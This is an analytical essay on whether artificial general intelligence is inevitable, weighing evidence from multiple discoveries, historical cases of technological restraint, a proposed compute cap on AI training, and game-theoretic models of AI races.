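The Mechanize founders' most recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of its level became available only around 2020. This estimate is rough, because the computing power a model needs depends on how good the training methods are. Even if the two-year gap is right, so many chips existed because customers were paying for them, and OpenAI had raised a great deal of money to use them. GPT-4 therefore shows how fast a technology can arrive when rich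 organisations are eager for it.

Other inventions took far longer. An essay in Asterisk by someone building a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them gives the hourglass as an example. People in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and the Egyptians had water clocks long before that, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Blown glass seems to have been available for about 1,300 years before anyone used it to make an hourglass.

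A determinist could reply that glass wasn't enough and that nobody had much use for an hourglass until the Middle Ages. That may well be true, but it changes the theory. If the conditions for an invention include people wanting it, the claim that inventions arrive once the conditions are in place becomes much harder to refute and much less interesting. It also no longer supports the unconditional claim, because a society might stop wanting an invention.

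### Isolated societies

Societies that had no contact are a better test, because they couldn't have shared their knowledge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues note that both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, money, dyed cotton, the number zero, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, and officials who collected taxes. They infer that the problems a society faces often have only one efficient solution each.

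The Spanish had not invented everything on the list themselves. The zero in their arithmetic, for instance, came from India by way of the Arab world. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and the connected societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa, which gives only two independent cases. The list also leaves out the differences. Ilija Lichkovski, replying to the Mechanize essay, complains that it picks similarities and plays down the ships and weapons that let the Spanish cross an ocean and conquer the Aztecs.

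Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia together with Australia. The three regions scored 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding the Americas, where 22 of the innovations appeared, lowered the score to 0.85. Kelly concludes that technological development follows the same direction whenever it happens.

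Some of that agreement comes from how the archaeologist John Troeng chose the 53 innovations. He picked ones that had originated independently in three regions, so a technology that only one region invented couldn't lower the score. Some comes from logic, since people need thread before they can make cloth. Kelly's sequence also starts with stone flakes and fire, which are so much older than sewing that almost any list covering that span would have a similar order. The first settlers of the Americas would also have brought these skills with them. Kelly has a few sequences that logic doesn't explain, such as pottery always coming before metalwork, and these are better evidence for him than the scores.

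In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes two further ways to exaggerate convergence. One is to define a civilization as a society with cities, writing, monuments and armies, and then to treat the fact that all civilizations have them as evidence of convergence. This definition excludes Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. The other way is to overlook technologies that left no durable remains, some of which may have been unlike anything elsewhere. In the second century, for example, the Kushan people built wooden towers at Peshawar that were 400 to 700 feet tall, and lightning eventually burned them to nothing.

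Some people would set all of this evidence aside because ancient societies were too different from modern capitalist ones. Robert Heilbroner, whose cautious determinism applied only to the capitalist period, thought the effects of technical change before capitalism were more a matter of chance. He may be right, in which case the Mesoamerican counterexamples below are much weaker evidence against determinism. But a determinist who dismisses them for this reason must also dismiss premodern examples of convergence, such as the Aztec street grids.

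### What counts as the same invention?

Historians have found 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Kelly argues that the electric light bulb was therefore inevitable, but he doesn't say the same of Edison's bulb. The 23 bulbs had different filaments, wires and shapes. He thinks only the abstract idea of an invention is inevitable, and that each added detail makes it less so.

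Kelly applies the same reasoning to fiction. Several writers published stories about boy wizards before J. K. Rowling did, including one whose hero was called Larry Potter, so Kelly thinks that some such story was bound to appear, although nobody else could have written Rowling's books. This example shows that anyone can make history look more or less inevitable by choosing how coarsely to describe it. Almost every children's fantasy is a multiple if it is described only as "a story about a child with magical powers", but almost none is if the finished texts are compared.

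AGI is usually defined only by what the system can do, so very different machines would count. That helps the people who think it is inevitable, since only one of many possible designs has to work. But it also limits what they can conclude about what form AGI will take. Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way", and they use this to argue that we have no real choice between AI tools and fully autonomous workers. Even if Kelly is entirely right, his version of convergence doesn't support that argument, because it leaves the form of an invention open.

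His case of the atomic bomb shows that having the idea for a machine can be far from building it. During the Second World War, six research teams separately worked out a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. They had all started from the same published physics, but secrecy kept most of them from learning the formula from each other. Only two of the six used it in their experiments, and only one of those two succeeded in making a bomb. The formula looks close to inevitable for that period. But building the bomb also took an enormous government programme, and the fact that six teams found the formula is not evidence that six governments would have paid for such a programme.

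### Wheels, gears and type

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that many societies had everything they needed for a technology and still didn't develop it. Drago runs Workshop Labs, a company that wants AI to assist workers and not replace them, so he has a commercial interest in this debate, as Mechanize does.

Drago's main example is the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures but didn't use carts, even though the Maya built straight, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Drago takes his account largely from a blog, but archaeologists have dug up clay animals on wheels at several sites in Mexico. Most are older than the Aztec empire, and it isn't certain that they were toys. The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push handcarts, and that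 the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs instead of pulling carts.

Whether this counts against Mechanize again depends on how the invention is described. The Americas and the Old World both came up with a disc that turns on an axle, so by that description the wheel is another multiple. But the Americas went without wheeled transport for thousands of years, until Europeans arrived. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilizations made independently, which is right only if "the wheel" means the disc and axle.

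Drago also cites the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that Greek craftsmen built around the second century BC to track the sun and moon. He says that nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century. Historians of technology roughly agree, although simpler geared calendars survive from the centuries between, so the skill may never have disappeared completely. The example undermines the idea that technologies accumulate steadily once invented. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they eventually arrive, because people did build complex clockwork again.

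Lichkovski uses the example of movable type. The Chinese scholar Shen Kuo, writing in the late eleventh century, recorded that Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in the 1040s, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg printed in Germany. Movable type had far less effect in China than in Europe. Lichkovski's explanation is that Chinese printers needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. A determinist can fairly call this a multiple, since printers in both places had the same idea. But the effects differed so much that knowing an invention will arrive isn't enough to predict how it will change a society.

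In all three examples, humanity eventually obtained the technology, but several centuries, and sometimes more than a thousand years, passed between the first appearance of an idea and its general use. Drago complains that defenders of inevitability can explain away any gap by waiting longer or by deciding afterwards that the technology wasn't important. This complaint is fair unless the defenders say in advance which technology they mean, what it requires and how long it should take.

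### Rare people and rare events

Lichkovski's broader objection is that a few people and moments have far more influence than all the others. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Lichkovski thinks that if Petrov had followed procedure, there would have been a full nuclear exchange, which would probably have ended advanced civilization. This is less certain than he makes it sound, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do. Lichkovski also accepts a theory that traces modern science to the medieval Catholic Church's breakup of kin networks, which made room for universities. He argues that history is so sensitive to accidents like these that the paths of technology should diverge over time.

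Determinists reply that accidents change when a technology arrives but not whether it does. On their view, if Europe hadn't produced modern science, some other society would have found another route to it, because science is so useful. Kelly extends this argument even to Albert Einstein, quoting an admiring biographer who thinks somebody else would have found relativity, though not for at least ten years.

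This is reasonable for Einstein, because other physicists were working on the same problems. It is much more speculative for modern science, which has arisen only once, so nobody can check how long another route would have taken. It fails for the event that Lichkovski feared in 1983. A war that destroyed industrial society could stop AGI from ever being built, and would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense. But Petrov's case doesn't refute the multiple-discovery argument, because his decision was about using a weapon that several countries had already built. Lichkovski has no cases in which one person's absence permanently prevented an invention, which he would need to refute the argument.

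Accidents add up to ever greater divergence only if nothing pulls the paths back together. When many people keep wanting the same technology, a failure in one place leaves the opportunity open to someone else, and the delay may be short. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong and lasting the demand for a technology is. Demand for AGI is strong now, but we can't learn from the history of the telephone whether it would survive a disaster, a long disappointment or a change in the law.

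### Removing one inventor and removing all of them

Merton himself wrote in 1963 that the inevitability of discoveries "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many capable people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton was warning funding agencies not to avoid duplication by supporting just one team per problem. If they cut the number of researchers far enough, he thought, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

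Simonton's data make it possible to put rough numbers on this. He found that the number of people behind each discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. If λ is the average number of people who independently make a given discovery in some period, the chance that exactly *k* people make it is

P(*k*) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / *k*!

Kelly takes the pattern as a sign that who finds what is essentially random. But the formula also covers discoveries that nobody made (*k* = 0), which no catalogue can include. If a catalogue has three discoveries made by two people for every one made by three, then λ is 1, and about 37% of the discoveries within reach went unmade in that period, as many as were made exactly once. The table shows the chances for other values of λ.

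| Average number of independent successes (λ) | Nobody succeeds | Exactly one succeeds | Two or more succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.3% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the work already under way would produce an average of five independent successes in a decade, losing a company that accounted for one of them would raise the chance of no success only from 0.7% to 1.8%. This is the situation the catalogues describe, and it is good evidence for the single-actor claim wherever several capable groups are already at work. A halt that reduced the average to 0.1 would probably prevent any success in that decade. The halt would have to last, though, because the chance of at least one success would reach 63% over ten such decades.

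The formula also assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. But AI companies buy their most advanced chips from a small number of suppliers, and many of these companies are subject to the same governments, so a single decision could hold back several at once. Catalogues of multiple discoveries can't show how often such a decision would last, because they leave out inventions that everybody gave up.

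## Have societies ever refused a technology they wanted?

AI Impacts is a small research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have pursued a technology, and might have expected to gain a lot from it, but held back because of harms that would have fallen mainly on others. Most arguments about particular cases are about whether anyone could have built the technology, and whether the people who could build it wanted it.

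### Two predictions from 1998

In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist, announced that he would clone a human being before any government could forbid it. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in WIRED. "If I don't do it, someone else will." The same year, Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel made a more general claim, "Whatever can be done, will be done." Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, quoted both men in a 2024 essay, along with other forecasts of human cloning from WIRED's back issues. These inevitability claims are unusually helpful because enough time has passed to check them.

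Human cloning once looked close. In 1996 researchers in Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning, but WIRED's writers expected a private laboratory to go ahead anyway. On its February 2001 cover, the magazine predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, a company with patents on animal cloning, told WIRED that it was surely happening already because it was "too bloody easy". At the end of 2002 the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes in visitors from space, claimed to have produced a cloned baby. As far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a human, according to STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020).

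WIRED's forecast was therefore wrong. But Seed gave no date for his claim that somebody would do it, and a defender of Grove can always argue that not enough time has passed.

It is harder to say what stopped human cloning. Karpf argues that the popular picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules, is false. Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team trying the same with people would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, risking every member's career, and private investors rarely pay for research that uncertain. This convincingly explains why no rogue laboratory managed it, but a simpler explanation for much of the period is that nobody knew how. In 2003 Scientific American reported on a study of 716 cloned monkey embryos, 33 of which were implanted without producing a clone. The researchers concluded that the techniques of the time could not clone primates,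 including humans. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, gives this failure as one reason the controversy faded.

Human cloning is weaker evidence for restraint than either side of the debate usually assumes. Barnett and colleagues accept it as a counterexample to their view but play it down because only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. They seem to be counting from the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. But scientists first convincingly cloned human embryos, to make stem cells, in 2013, and the first cloned monkeys were reported in 2018. Restraint has lasted about 13 years if we count from the embryos and about eight if we count from the monkeys.

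Some people wanted human cloning during those years, but not many, and demand had fallen. Greely (2020), in *A real mystery*, points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, so the law can't be the whole explanation. He adds that researchers had meanwhile found a way to make stem cells from adult tissue, which removed much of the medical reason for cloning embryos. The idea still attracts some people. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes reports in 2026 that the founder of a startup, R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as replacement bodies for the old and sick. The company denies that it intends to create human clones.

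### Gene editing and recombinant DNA

Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos has failed once but mostly held. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. They could pass the changes on to their children. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no one else is known to have done it in the eight years since. But the technique was cheap enough for one determined researcher to use without permission. If the aim was that nobody should ever edit a baby's genes, restraint failed in 2018. The same standard applies to the claim that someone will build AGI, because one builder is enough to make it true.

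Biologists imposed an earlier pause on themselves. By 1974 they could splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and many were eager to use it. That July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the danger. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety precautions and resumed most of the work after a pause of about seven months. The journalist Garrison Lovely counts this as a success for restraint in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), and it was. It is good evidence that competing researchers can stop together for a short time. But the scientists always meant to go back to work, so the pause is not evidence that researchers can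 give up a technology.

### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Nuclear power is a better example of a technology that people wanted and had already built. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* traces the gap to ever stricter regulation, and estimates that no plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also hurt the industry, so regulation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Italy went further and banned nuclear power, while France embraced it.

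The restraint then reinforced itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a fairly constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. When utilities stopped ordering plants, builders stopped learning, costs stayed high, and fewer customers wanted a reactor. Most designs in use today are more than fifty years old. Americans reduced their use of nuclear power without a police state or an economic collapse, which is the main point of *Muddling Along*. But they kept their existing plants, and other countries kept building new ones. The restraint limited only the technology's expansion, and it began decades after the invention.

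Geoengineering research may be the strongest of AI Impacts' cases, at least judging by the estimated benefits and costs. One proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, a ratio of at least 100 to 1. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal wrote about it in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years, but activists have since stopped even small outdoor experiments. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

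No government has needed geoengineering badly yet, because most of the damage from warming is still to come. The need was already urgent in AI Impacts' third case, human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died but received little credit for a faster vaccine, so they had a strong incentive to refuse.

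The biggest weakness in all three cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the benefits to society were huge but it isn't clear that any one company or government could have kept much of them. A drug company that sped up its vaccine by a month would not have earned close to the value of the lives saved. AGI companies expect to be paid for what they build, so we should be careful about concluding that people would forgo a trillion dollars of revenue because they have forgone public benefits worth that much.

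### Technologies left on the drawing board

Matthijs Maas has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection. In England, investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

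Maas's list mixes very different cases. Maas says electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as likely to be the reason. Teller's bomb would have been far too large for any sensible military purpose. The list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan. "Ban" is too strong, since the shogunate licensed gunsmiths and kept guns itself. But the country did stop developing firearms while it was at peace and faced no serious foreign attack.

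Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish and that some governments simply decided a project wouldn't work. But he argues that the historical record understates restraint, because cancelled proposals are less well remembered than the weapons governments built. Some barely appear in the record or are lost, and people then assume they were never practical. He is probably right that we undercount cases of restraint, but nobody knows by how much, and a correct count would also have to exclude projects that deserved to be cancelled on technical grounds.

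### When restraint failed

Barnett and colleagues have four cases on the other side:

- Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, and Protestantism spread anyway.
- Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States.
- In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for officials to read messages. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.
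- Many countries built nuclear weapons and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

Some of these failures were partial. Protestantism made little headway in Spain or Italy, where censorship was one of several measures used against it. More importantly, in all four cases the technology already existed when the attempt to restrain it began. The Catholic kings used printing presses and wanted to control what other people printed. The British were trying to keep a technology from spreading abroad. No government tried to prevent the wartime project that produced the first atomic bomb, and efforts to limit nuclear weapons came afterwards.

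This matters because copying is much easier than inventing. Someone who copies a machine knows it works and what it is good for, and can often buy or steal the plans. AI Impacts concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than the spread of something that already exists. Mechanize's cases are therefore good evidence that an AGI, once built, would be very hard to contain, especially if it were software that fits on a disk. They are much weaker evidence about whether governments could stop companies from building the first one.

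### Substitutes and slow rewards

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold back from a technology if something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price, or if its advantages take decades to arrive. Countries can do without nuclear power because they can burn coal or gas, and any advantage from human cloning would take a generation to arrive because the cloned children would have to grow up. But if a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they argue that attempts to prevent its development will fail, although it may be possible to delay or regulate it.

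The rule explains many cases well. Most parents who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos screened, so they don't need gene editing. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that Lovely praises for saving the ozone layer, banned chemicals that industry was able to replace. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025), who supports restraint, accepts part of the argument. He notes that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, but he thinks they chose not to. He adds that others have a poor record of preventing a great power from getting a technology it strongly wanted.

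Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, and the result is mixed. The weapons are far more destructive than anything else and work immediately, and several countries did build them. Yet according to Verfassungsblog, governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a lasting arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Lovely writes in The Guardian that many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared every country able to build the bomb would do so, and credits the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and deliberate diplomacy with preventing this.

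Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection instead of their own nuclear weapons, so they are weaker evidence against the rule. But Sweden had no formal alliance and still gave up an advanced nuclear weapons programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These decisions suggest that governments weigh the military advantage of even the most powerful weapon against its financial cost, the harm to their reputation and the danger it brings.

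Barnett and colleagues say that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. The many prosperous countries without nuclear weapons are some evidence against assuming that every country must take up a decisive technology. They are weaker evidence against the claim that someone will build AGI, because their abstention didn't stop nuclear weapons from existing. One country could likewise build AGI even if thirty others refused.

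Substitutes can also change. Drago points out that for a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price, until governments subsidized solar and wind power and the cost came down. Someone applying a fixed rule about substitutes in 1980 would have predicted that people could not turn away from coal. Lovely notes that fossil fuels still provide 82% of the world's energy, so the shift is far from complete. But if governments can help create a substitute by subsidizing it, they have some influence over whether the rule applies. For AGI, the obvious candidate is narrower AI tools that help people do their jobs.

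### How to test the rule

Drago's complaint about judging importance afterwards is most serious here, because it would make the rule impossible to disprove. Whenever people went without a technology, Barnett and colleagues could say it hadn't been decisive. They also started with a broader claim, that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and narrowed it when they came to the exceptions.

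This is a little unfair, because some of their reasons don't depend on the outcome. Anyone could have worked out in 1997 that a clone would take twenty years to grow up, or that coal could replace uranium. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming, how soon it must come, or how long people must hold out for restraint to count as a success.

With those numbers, researchers could test the rule fairly. They would start with a broad list of technologies that somebody tried to restrain, including the abandoned projects in Maas's collection. Assessors who didn't know the outcomes would rate each technology using only estimates from the time, such as how much the first adopter expected to gain within ten years and how much the best substitute cost. Researchers would then check whether anyone had developed it within, say, thirty years of its becoming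 feasible. The rule predicts that nearly every highly rated technology would get built, so it would be wrong if a third of them didn't.

Such a test would need many more than four cases. If restraint worked half the time against decisive technologies, four failures in a row would still happen by chance about one time in 16, and Mechanize didn't choose its four cases at random. Even 20 failures out of 20 would not show that restraint is hopeless, because if it worked one time in ten, 20 straight failures would still occur about 12% of the time.

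Geoengineering would be hard for the raters to score. It is cheap, would act within months or years, and would cool the planet faster than any other method, so it might well receive a high score. But the country that paid for it would share the benefits with everyone else. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably insist that only the adopter's own advantage counts, as long as they said so before seeing the result.

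### How AGI compares

The past cases suggest several features that make restraint easier or harder. The table gives rough judgements of how AGI compares with three other technologies on each.

| Feature | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of the advantage | Small, and slow to arrive | Large and immediate | Moderate and immediate | Probably very large, speed uncertain |
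| Substitutes | Other fertility treatments | A powerful ally, for some states | Weaker encryption | Narrower AI tools, for many tasks |
| Cost of entry | Fairly low | Very high | Almost nothing | Very high now, but falling |
| Visibility | Low before a birth | Fairly high | Very low | High for data centres, low for what they are computing |
| Dependence on few suppliers | Low | High, for bomb fuel | None | High, for advanced chips |
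| Verifiability | Possible once a child is born | Good, with some failures | Very poor | Promising but unproven |

Judged by the advantage it offers, AGI looks like the hardest technology of all to refuse. If it can do nearly any job, every industry and every army has a reason to want it. AI Impacts replied in 2023 that politicians don't know AGI would be so useful and only know that somebody is telling them so, in terms much like the hype around other technologies. That reply is weaker now that AI systems do a great deal of paid work, but the size and speed of the further gain from AGI are still guesses. Lovely similarly argues that people would suffer at once if they lost fossil fuels, while nobody's life depends on AGI yet because it doesn't exist.

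Writing in Verfassungsblog, Maas lists factors that have helped governments abandon projects in the past, including long development with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. A half-finished nuclear aircraft earns nothing, but each generation of language models brings in customers who help pay for the next. Several companies are working towards AGI, so no single owner can cancel it. Lovely says that large majorities of Americans have opposed superhuman AI on the few occasions when pollsters asked, but it is unclear how much they would give up to prevent it.

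Building AGI currently takes very large, expensive data centres, which makes restraint easier. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is easy to find, whereas looking for every copy of an encryption program would have been hopeless. It is harder to know what happens inside, and AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous model could look much like one updating a search engine. A ban that nobody can check may restrain only those who choose to comply. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then continued to develop them in secret.

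AGI also leaves less room for error than nuclear power does. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that most utilities obey removes most of the problem. But a single AGI that someone misused, or that nobody controlled, might endanger everyone, so restraining AI as successfully as governments restrained nuclear power might not be enough.

### A cap on computation

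Aguirre describes in some detail how governments could refuse. The only known way to make powerful general AI, he notes, is to run enormous computations on specialized chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced of these chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and a handful of others, including Nvidia, design them. Governments that controlled those few companies could restrict AI development without monitoring every programmer.

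He proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. No system had reached the training limit when he wrote in March 2025. Projects using at least 10²⁵ FLOP would have to report to a regulator. A cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which he estimates would take roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need about 32 years of continuous work to reach the training limit. Exceeding the limit within a few months would require a hundred times as many chips, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide.

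The chips would help with enforcement. Each could contain a secret cryptographic key, as many mobile phones already do, and stop working without regular permission from a supervisor. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The time a chip takes to respond to a station's signal sets a maximum distance between them, and nobody can make a chip seem closer than it is because signals can't travel faster than light.

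Aguirre suggests introducing this in stages. The US government would first ask companies to halt any training run above the limit, and require registration and controls on chips within about a year. The United States and China would then negotiate an agreement with the other countries that make advanced chips, and create an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy the best hardware.

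He intends the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence. He admits that a limit on computation is imprecise and probably wouldn't prevent AGI unless it was set quite low. For AGI he relies more on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Developers would have to pay for any harm such a system did, even if they had been careful, and he hopes most would decide not to build one. A company that expected enormous profits might still accept the risk. This part of the plan is closer to the regulation of nuclear power than to a ban.

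The main objection is that the limit would soon become ineffective. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the cost of the same hardware performance fell by about 30% each year. If both trends held for the most capable models, after five years developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP system with about 10²⁵ FLOP, and matching a $1 billion training run would cost less than $2 million. Thousands of organisations could afford that, including some unknown to regulators.

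Aguirre replies that the agency could keep lowering the limit, and that even a temporary cap would give people time to understand the danger and build stronger institutions. AI Impacts adds that methods would improve much more slowly during a long halt, because money and talented researchers would go elsewhere. That slowdown seems likely where progress depends on expensive experiments, as much of the recent progress has, but less likely for ideas that someone can test on a few chips. A falling limit would also begin to restrict ordinary businesses and universities, and their objections would grow just as the agency needed more support.

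On this evidence, a cap could probably work for some years, but nobody can say whether it could work for a century. Most of the global pauses AI Impacts has found lasted about 50 years. Lovely concedes that nobody can know that people won't build AGI over many thousands of years, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether they build it in five years or in 100. A 50-year pause would refute the claim that AGI is coming soon whatever anyone does.

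Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want superintelligence. The plan depends on those decisions, and chips can't enforce them.

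## Does competition leave anyone free to stop?

A company or government might want to stop building AGI but carry on because it expects a rival to continue. Dario Amodei made this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company didn't build powerful AI, he wrote, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

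Amodei was describing two rivalries, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Governments could order all the companies to stop, but no authority could order both countries to. In both cases, the argument starts from the claim that one side can't prevent AGI by stopping alone. It supports the broader claim that the rivals can't prevent AGI by acting together only if they would fail to stop even when all of them preferred to. That depends on what each could gain by continuing while the others stopped.

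### Two games

Suppose two sides each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one side's score for each outcome in two versions of this choice, where higher is better. The two versions differ only in the last row.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 4 | 4 |
| This side holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |
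| Both sides race | 2 | 2 |
| This side races and the other holds back | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. If the other side holds back, racing earns 5 points and holding back earns 4. If the other side races, racing earns 2 and holding back earns 0. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Promises don't help unless something enforces them, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

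The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, a side that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too, because restraint then yields 4 and racing yields 3. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. For example, racing is slightly better at 60% (2.6 to 2.4), and restraint is slightly better at 70% (2.8 to 2.7).

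Expectations therefore decide the outcome of a stag hunt but not of a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments in a stag hunt will race if both think the race is unstoppable, but they will hold back if they trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race either way, so believing that AGI is inevitable would not change what they did.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are easy to confuse because holding back alone is the worst outcome in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus among AI developers that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, but that view is consistent with either game. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether a laboratory would stop if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

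The two sides may also have different incentives. If racing alone is worth 5 to China and only 3 to the United States, China will race whatever it expects the United States to do, and an American government that understands this will race too. A race will therefore start if even one side has an incentive to race regardless of what the other does, or if the other side wrongly believes it has one.

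Trust is also harder to establish when there are more rivals. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every rival also holds back, and a company should risk it only when the chance of that is above two-thirds. Suppose too that each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest. With two rivals, the chance that both hold back is 81%, so the company should hold back as well. With four, the chance is just under 66%, so it should race, even though it has good reason to trust each rival individually. A common regulator would help, because the companies' decisions would no longer be independent.

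### Which game is it?

Three kinds of assumption do most to settle which game describes the contest over AGI.

| Assumption about | Favours a prisoner's dilemma | Favours a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | The first to succeed gains a large and lasting advantage | The advantage is small or temporary, or provokes an attack |
| Losing control | Leaders are confident that they can control what they build | Leaders fear their own AI as well as their rival's |
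| Verification | A secret project could succeed before anyone noticed | Rivals would notice in time to respond |

Suppose first that a side that races alone has a chance *q* of losing control of its AI, and scores 0 if that happens. Its average score is then 5(1 − *q*), which is below the 4 for mutual restraint once *q* is above 20%. If losing control is much worse than being beaten, and scores −5, any chance above 10% is enough. Leaders act on the chance they believe in, so two governments with the same evidence can differ on whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint.

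This danger makes an agreement more attractive, but it doesn't make holding back alone any safer, because the rival that keeps going might lose control too. Someone who trusts their own engineers more than the rival's may even conclude they have a duty to race.

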